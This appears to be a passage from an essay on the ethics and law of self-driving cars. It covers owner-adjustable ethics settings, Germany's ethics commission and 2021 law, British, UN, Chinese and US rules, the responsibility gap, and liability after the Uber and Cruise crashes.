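None of these tests used a robotaxi company's own software, which outsiders can't examine. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, which don't rely on the contrast between a person's skin and a dark background, though a small child is a small target for any sensor. The results matter more for camera-only systems such as Tesla's. Regulators have good reason to ask companies for detection rates by age and skin tone, but the results don't show that robotaxis hit children or dark-skinned people more often. Seven pedestrian injury crashes would be too few to tell, even if Waymo published the pedestrians' ages and skin tones.

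### Would it become wrong to drive yourself?

If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, the argument about morality could count against human drivers instead. Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, philosophers at Monash University in Australia, argued this in 2017 in "When human beings are like drunk robots". They wrote that selling self-driving cars is unethical as long as the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. But once the cars pose less risk to other people, anyone who insists on driving exposes others to a danger she could easily avoid. Societies already forbid drunk driving for that reason, so Sparrow and Howard concluded that human driving should become illegal too. They based the argument on risk to third parties because a driver may be entitled to risk her own life but not the life of, for example, a cyclist.

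Crash data give the comparison with drunk driving some support. NHTSA's *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (2015) found that a driver at the usual American alcohol limit was about four times as likely to crash as a sober one. According to Waymo's figures, the average human driver has between five and six times as many injury crashes per mile as a Waymo. The two ratios cover different kinds of crash, so they are only roughly comparable.

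Even good drivers may have more injury crashes per mile than Waymo's cars. If the worst tenth of drivers caused half of all injury crashes, the other nine tenths would still have about 2.1 per million miles, three times Waymo's 0.67. But the evidence doesn't cover snowy villages or towns without robotaxis, so it gives nobody there a duty to stop driving. Nyholm and Smids also point out that people could make their own driving safer, for example with devices that limit their speed or stop them from starting the car when drunk. If that closed most of the gap, a ban on human driving would be harder to justify.

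One can also reply that fewer deaths don't settle a complaint about how a machine decides. Residents of the poor half of the invented city could still object that the robotaxis drive less carefully on their streets, and Sparrow and Howard's argument doesn't rebut that objection. Sparrow later argued that a machine's decisions are never really moral decisions. The two views are compatible, because the earlier one concerns the risk to other people and the later one concerns what it takes to act ethically.

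But the residents' complaint is a much stronger reason to make the company take equal care everywhere than to bring back human drivers, because with human drivers the residents would get hurt more often. Anyone who thinks a human should make these choices, whatever the results, has to say how many injuries that is worth. At the rates Waymo reports, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over those 271 million miles.

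## Who should set the car's values, and who answers for them?

If a self-driving car is not a moral agent, we should question the people who gave it its values when it crowds a cyclist. But it isn't obvious who should choose those values, because the owner, the manufacturer and the state all have some claim to.

### A setting for the owner

If a company programs a car to sacrifice one person for another, the victim's family may sue the company. *Self-driving cars need ‘adjustable ethics’ set by owners*, published in The Conversation in 2014, proposed shifting the liability to owners by letting them choose their car's values.

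In his August 2014 article, Lin argued that letting owners choose the car's settings wouldn't protect the company. He imagined settings that would save hybrid cars over petrol guzzlers, rich people over poor people, or Christians over Muslims. A woman hit because of such a setting could sue the company for writing an algorithm that made her a target, and for letting the owner switch it on. Lin thought a setting that put the owner's life above the lives of five or 100 strangers was similarly offensive.

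The owner might also be in a worse legal position than an ordinary driver. A court can excuse a driver who swerves on reflex to save herself, but an owner who chose the setting months earlier meant the car to hit somebody else. Lin compared this to the difference between manslaughter and murder, which seems too strong. Somebody who buys a heavy SUV to protect her family also knows that it makes people in smaller cars more likely to die in a collision, but people don't consider the purchase premeditated killing.

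Jason Millar, who devised the tunnel problem, argued in *Proxy Prudence* that a robot can act as a moral proxy, carrying out a moral choice on a person's behalf. If Google sets a car to always protect its passenger, the car is acting for Google, even if the passenger would rather die than hit a child. In a Robohub article, Millar called this paternalism, the term doctors use for treating patients without their consent. A very old driver, he noted, might always choose to sacrifice herself for a child. He accepted that designers can't ask passengers about everything, and wanted them to ask only about the most serious choices.

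The medical comparison supports less than Millar wanted. A patient may refuse chemotherapy and risk her own life, but no hospital would let her decide that another patient should die. So the comparison is a good reason to let the old woman take on more risk than the law requires, but not to let her neighbour shift his risk onto the child.

### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, describe a car with a knob that the passenger can set from altruist through impartial to egoist. They thought this had a legal advantage, because many legal systems have a defence of necessity for people who harm others to escape a serious danger. A driver who kills pedestrians because swerving would kill him may be able to use this defence. A programmer who makes the same choice for him is in no danger herself, so the defence may not cover her. The passenger who sets the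 knob is choosing about his own life, so the defence might cover him.

The knob has no effect when the passenger is safe, for example when the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by. In such cases, Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths. A human driver who stayed on course could say that he had let the larger group die rather than killed them. Contissa and colleagues thought that someone who chose the car's behaviour in advance couldn't rely on that distinction.

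In the more realistic version, the knob sets a weight between 0 and 1 for the passenger's life, and the other person's life gets the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of death and takes the path with the lower score. These are three of their examples:

| Passenger's weight | Other person's weight | If the car swerves | If it goes straight | Scores (swerve, straight) | Choice |
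|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% chance the passenger dies | 90% chance the other person dies | 0.30, 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% | 70% | 0.30, 0.28 | Go straight |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 10% | 100% | 0.095, 0.05 | Go straight |

In the last row, the car kills somebody for certain to spare its passenger a one-in-ten risk. Contissa and colleagues doubted that this would be legal. They thought each legal system would have to decide how selfish a setting could be, and that a manufacturer whose knob allowed illegal settings would share the liability. They expected insurers to charge more for selfish settings. So the state would still have to set a numerical limit, and the owner could choose only within it.

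### Would free choice make everyone less safe?

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would produce a prisoner's dilemma, the two-sided form of the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues described.

This example uses two invented families, the Adamses and the Bakers. Over a very long time, each family's car has to choose once between saving the one family member inside it and saving three members of the other family. The table gives the deaths in each family.

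| | The Bakers' car minimises deaths | The Bakers' car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| **The Adamses' car minimises deaths** | Adams 1, Baker 1 | Adams 4, Baker 0 |
| **The Adamses' car protects its passenger** | Adams 0, Baker 4 | Adams 3, Baker 3 |

The Adamses lose one fewer person if their own car is selfish, whatever the Bakers do, and the same is true for the Bakers. If both families reason this way, six people die instead of two. Gogoll and Müller thought that even people who started with an unselfish setting would switch once they noticed others taking advantage of them, until "nobody is ready to sacrifice themselves for the greater number".

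The argument depends on people caring little about strangers. If the Adamses choose the unselfish setting, they lose one more of their own family and save three Bakers. Whichever setting the Bakers choose, the Adamses will prefer the unselfish one if they value a Baker's life at more than a third of an Adams's. This corresponds to a passenger weight below 0.75 on the knob. So moderately selfish people would not face the dilemma, unless they resented being the only ones to make the sacrifice.

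It also matters that three people are at risk outside the car and only one inside. In the tunnel problem, one passenger and one child are at risk, so the setting affects who dies but not how many.

Gogoll and Müller proposed that the state require the same setting in every car, one that minimises harm to everybody affected. But a car can treat people impartially in more than one way. In another example from Contissa and colleagues, going straight gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% chance. A car that minimises expected deaths would go straight, since the expected number is 0.9 rather than 1.8. A rule that the philosopher Derek Leben based on John Rawls's theory of justice would reduce the risk faced by whoever is worst off, so the car would swerve. Contissa and colleagues objected that somebody who didn't know which of the four people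 she would be should prefer the first rule, which gives her a 22.5% chance of dying instead of 45%.

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings. He argues that personal settings would mostly be selfish, and that a mandatory one would take a moral decision away from the people whose lives depend on it. It would also use some people merely as a means of saving others. He compares a mandatory setting to a hospital that kills one healthy visitor to give organs to five patients. Even someone who cares only about outcomes might oppose this, because people would become afraid of hospitals.

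He imagines a committee of human experts who can freeze time just before a crash and take as long as they like to decide whom the car should hit. He thinks it would be just as wrong for them to decide without consulting the people affected, so his objection isn't that a machine would be making the choice.

Bracanović wants cars to have no rules for choosing one life over another. That is possible in the rare crash, where a car could brake in a straight line. It is harder in ordinary traffic, where a car passing a cyclist has to leave a gap of some particular size.

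### What Mercedes said about its passengers

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to protect whoever buys the car. According to Motor Authority, *Car and Driver* reported on 7 October 2016 that Mercedes-Benz had already decided its self-driving cars would put their occupants first. The magazine quoted Christoph von Hugo, the company's manager of driver assistance systems, as saying "Save the one in the car."

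Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, gave von Hugo's reasoning, which the headlines mostly left out. He argued that crashes are chaotic, so if a car sacrifices itself to spare some pedestrians, there is no way to know what will happen to them next. The car should therefore save the people it can certainly save.

This point is about uncertainty and resembles Davnall's case for braking in a straight line. But a car almost always has more information about its own passenger than about anyone outside, so a rule of saving whoever it is most certain of saving will favour the passenger nearly every time, even if nobody at the company thinks passengers matter more. Suppose a car has a 90% chance of saving its passenger on one path and a 40% chance of saving each of three pedestrians on another. Under this rule, the car takes the first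 path, although the second would save more people on average (1.2 instead of 0.9).

Within two weeks, Mercedes said that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed the full statement from the parent company, Daimler. In it, Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to "weigh the value of human lives", that it had never decided in favour of occupants, and that German law didn't permit a decision for one person and against another. *Car and Driver* had not heard of any problem with its report when Jalopnik contacted it. These accounts leave it unclear whether the magazine made a mistake or von Hugo said something his employer regretted.

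Daimler also promised to follow the law and whatever society found acceptable. That is a sensible position for a company, but it left the decision to others, and German law at the time gave little guidance on how to program a car for such a crash.

### Germany's ethics commission

The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) first met on 30 September 2016, a week before the *Car and Driver* report. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop and the head of the federation of consumer organisations. A member of Daimler's management board and Volkswagen's head of research also sat on it, so manufacturers had a say in the rules alongside the other members.

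The commission published 20 rules in June 2017. They allow the state to license self-driving cars only if the cars promise to cause less harm than human drivers, and tell designers to prevent dilemmas from arising, for instance by making cars drive defensively. For crashes that the car can't avoid, the main rules are:

- The car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
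- The car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- Nobody may "offset" victims against one another, which means treating one person's death as the price of saving others.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't.

The ban on personal features is the clearest of these. It rules out most of the preferences the Moral Machine measured. It would also stop a car from using Leonard Evans's figures on who is likely to survive a crash, even to save lives.

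The rule against offsetting victims is hard to reconcile with the one that lets cars reduce the number of injuries. The commission's explanation began with a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere instruments. The commission thought that programming a car was different, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk in advance although it harms a few people.

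The comparison works only if, as the commission required, the programming lowers every road user's risk equally. A rule of saving the larger group doesn't do that, because it helps people who usually walk with friends much more than people who always walk alone, who are never in the larger group. The commission also insisted that a car may not sacrifice one person to save several, but added that this might not hold if all of them were already in danger. It admitted that its members had not agreed on this and asked for more research.

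One of the commission's rules comes close to the argument that machines without morality decide badly. The commission wrote that engineers can't standardise technical systems to replace "a responsible driver with the moral capacity to make correct judgements". Its reason was partly legal. In Germany, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court can look at what happened and decide not to blame him. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, notes that German lawyers have discussed such drivers for a century. In 1915 Josef Kohler described a motorist who can't stop and can only steer towards one person or another, and thought the law shouldn't punish him. But a programmer has to write the car's instructions before the crash, so she can't plead that she panicked.

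The headline quotation in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, is that programmers "should not decide who lives and who dies". The guidelines' ban on using personal features stops programmers from deciding by age, but when a crash is unavoidable, whom the car hits still depends on the software.

### From ethical rules to technical requirements

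In July 2021 Germany became the first country with a comprehensive law on driverless cars. According to Kirchmair, the law made some of the commission's rules binding. It requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering human life, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

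The law omits the ban on offsetting victims, and it doesn't require saving the larger number either. If a car must hit either five people or one, a company can apparently choose either rule. Kirchmair calls this a serious gap because he thinks neither companies nor private individuals should make such decisions. He argues that the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to protect life, may support saving the larger number, though most German legal scholars believe human dignity forbids it.

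More detail followed in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the transport ministry's ordinance on approving and operating these cars. To avoid collisions, a car has to do the following:

1. Detect other road users, bystanders, animals and objects nearby.
2. Weigh the risks to everything the law protects, and predict how the people, animals and objects will move.
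3. Carry out a suitable manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving.

The ordinance requires the car to assume, in its predictions, that moving vehicles can slow down by at most 10 m/s². By setting this limit, the state has in effect made a small choice between safety and traffic flow. Mobileye's rules depend on a similar assumption, but there a company chooses the limit. When both vehicles are doing 50 km/h, a self-driving car that takes 0.2 seconds to react and can brake at 8 m/s² needs a gap of about 5.2 metres if the vehicle in front can brake at 10 m/s², and about 2.8 metres if that vehicle can only brake at 8 m/s².

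Kirchmair also describes the "Mercedes rule", a provision the government added in response to von Hugo's remark. When a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not treat protecting the others as less important. On the ethical knob, this would roughly mean forbidding any weight above 0.5 for the passenger.

German law brings in a person when everyday driving calls for judgment. According to the Library of Congress (2021), a self-driving car must be able to obey traffic law by itself. If it could continue only by breaking that law, it must enter a state of minimal risk, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. A technical supervisor, who monitors the car remotely, can switch it off at any time and approve certain manoeuvres. So if a tree branch blocked the lane, as in Lin's example, and the car could pass only by crossing a solid centre line, it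 would stop and wait for help. This keeps a person responsible for bending the rules, but remote helpers can be wrong, as the school bus case in Austin showed.

The regulator can also demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms. This partly answers Goodall's worry that a company could hide a preference for its own customers inside a neural network. But with an end-to-end network, the regulator might get billions of numbers and still have to test the car to find any such preference.

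### Britain, the United Nations and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparisons, because a careful and competent driver is sober and watches the road. The Act contains no rule about whom a car should hit. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from 2026.

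The standard of a careful and competent driver doesn't settle how a car should share out risk. Such drivers disagree about how long to wait behind a cyclist, and so did the experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed. A fleet could also be safer than these drivers overall while taking less care in one half of a city than in the other.

When officials define a good driver in numbers, they can leave out moral qualities. United Nations Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. It includes a model of an attentive human driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to notice the danger when another vehicle cuts in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels 19 metres in that time. The self-driving system must avoid the cut-in crashes that this driver would avoid. The model covers attention and reflexes, which are easy to measure, but not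 consideration for other people.

In January 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles agreed on a draft of a broader regulation for self-driving systems and sent it to the UN's vehicle standards forum, which scheduled a vote for June. The draft would require a company to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, and to keep reporting on the cars once they were on the road. New UN regulations take effect at least six months after governments receive formal notice, so this one couldn't bind anyone before the end of 2026. Like the British Act, it is mainly about whether the car is safe, and it leaves most decisions about whom to protect to the manufacturer.

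China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for research and development on automated driving in July 2025. They put human life and safety first and call for fairness, transparency and clear responsibility, but they don't have the force of a statute. The principles are also too general to determine, for example, how much a car should slow down beside a row of parked cars.

### The United States

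American federal law has no rule on whom a self-driving car should protect. In September 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued voluntary guidance that included ethics among 15 topics for companies to address. One of its examples was a car that can get past a double-parked car only by illegally crossing a double yellow line. NHTSA asked companies to make such decisions deliberately and openly. A year later, it published a new version that left ethics out.

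NHTSA can still order a recall if a car's behaviour creates an unreasonable risk. State laws mostly cover permits, insurance and who counts as the driver. In Texas, for instance, the owner of the driving system counts as the operator under traffic law. Since July 2026, California has let police send companies notices about traffic violations by their driverless cars. These rules make somebody answer for an illegal turn, but they don't cover how a company should weigh a passenger's time against a cyclist's safety. In the United States, the manufacturer therefore chooses most of the car's values, and the courts may judge the choice after somebody gets hurt.

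### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known reason to doubt that anybody can fairly answer for such a car. In a 2004 article on learning machines, he argued roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she can know how it will behave and has control over it.
2. The people who make and use a learning machine can't predict or fully control what it will do, because its behaviour changes with experience.
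3. So there are cases where nobody can fairly take responsibility for what the machine does.

Matthias thought that society would have to either give up such machines or accept the gap.

Suppose a self-driving car's neural network has learned from millions of video clips, and an accidental pattern in those clips makes the car pass a cyclist far too closely. No engineer could have predicted this particular act, but any competent engineer knows that networks pick up accidental patterns, and the company decided how much to test the car and where to let it drive. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though he couldn't predict which one. Matthias's argument therefore shows that nobody chose the particular act, but not that nobody is responsible for the risk.

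Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued in 2015 that users should share responsibility for crashes. They worried that making manufacturers pay for every crash might discourage them from building cars that would save lives. They also rejected a permanent duty for users to watch the road, because people are bad at it and blind people could not use the cars. Everyone who uses a self-driving car exposes other people to a small risk, and an owner whose car hits somebody has done the same as the other users but had worse luck. So they proposed that all users pay, through a tax or compulsory insurance.

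A per-mile charge to pay for injury crashes could be small. If Waymo's 183 injury crashes had cost an average of $100,000 each (an invented figure), a charge of about 7 cents a mile would have paid for all of them, including those other drivers caused. Robotaxi passengers already pay something like this, since the company pays for insurance out of their fares.

Sharing the cost of crashes makes sense as a way to compensate victims, but it is less convincing as an account of who should answer for the car's choices. A passenger can't see or change the weights behind those choices. And if users pay for every crash whatever the company does, the company has less reason to prevent crashes.

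### How the law assigns it

Most legal systems first consider the victim's need for compensation. In Germany, a vehicle's registered keeper must pay for injuries it causes even if nobody was at fault, and the limit for deaths and injuries doubles to €10 million if the car was driving itself. The keeper's insurer usually pays first and then has to recover the money from the manufacturer. The DPMA, Germany's patent office, quotes Alexander Dobrindt, the transport minister in 2017, as telling parliament it was "obvious that liability lies with the producer" in automated mode, but this oversimplifies the process.

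A 2018 British law similarly makes the insurer pay and lets it claim against whoever was at fault. Under Shenzhen's 2022 rules, the owner or manager of a driverless car compensates the victim when the car is to blame, and can then claim against the manufacturer if the car was defective.

The claim against the manufacturer is often hard to prove, because an outsider has to show that the software was defective. A European Union directive that member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026 makes this easier. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

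American juries can divide responsibility for a crash between a driver and a company. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, killed a young woman in Florida while the driver was reaching for his phone. In August 2025, a Miami jury put 67% of the responsibility on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million as punishment. A robotaxi has no human driver to share the responsibility.

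### What happened to Uber and Cruise

Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the Tempe crash, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors did charge the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

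Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so it is hard to call charging her unjust. But the people who programmed the one-second delay before emergency braking, and those who cut the crew from two to one, faced no charges. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish says people like Vasquez can become a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame and protect the company.

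After the San Francisco crash, Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. It also paid penalties to three authorities:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's utilities regulator | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report in a federal investigation |

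In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis altogether.

All three penalties were for what people at Cruise told officials or didn't tell them, not for the decision to make the car pull over after a side impact without knowing where the woman was. The settlement and the loss of the business may have hurt the company far more than the fines, but nobody had to explain to a court why the car had that rule.

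### Does anybody answer for the choice?

The victim of a self-driving car is likely to get compensation, probably more reliably than someone hit by an uninsured driver. The victim may also get a better explanation. The NTSB could reconstruct what Uber's software registered to within tenths of a second, while a human driver often says only that they didn't see the pedestrian.

Blame is harder to place. Many people contributed to the Tempe crash, and prosecutors charged the one whose mistake was easiest to prove. But neither that crash nor Cruise's is a good example of Matthias's responsibility gap, because engineers wrote the rules that mattered most. The public could have held someone responsible for those rules, but prosecutors and regulators have few offences that fit a bad design decision when responsibility for it is spread across a large company.

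Legislators can change that. Britain's Act makes it an offence for companies to withhold or falsify safety information about their self-driving cars, and a more serious offence if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. This would cover a case like Cruise's reports, but not a company that told the regulator everything and chose its weights badly.

None of this is enough for someone who agrees with Sparrow, because a company can't feel remorse. Its employees can, though, and an engineer who set the braking delay might feel much as a driver would after a crash, even though she wasn't there.

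The choices that nobody has to answer for now are mostly smaller. If a fleet passes cyclists 20 centimetres closer than it should, most cyclists will get home unhurt and have nothing to sue over. A few more will be injured each year, but none will be able to show that the 20 centimetres caused the injury. A regulator could detect the problem by measuring the gaps across the whole fleet, and could then ask the company who had approved them.
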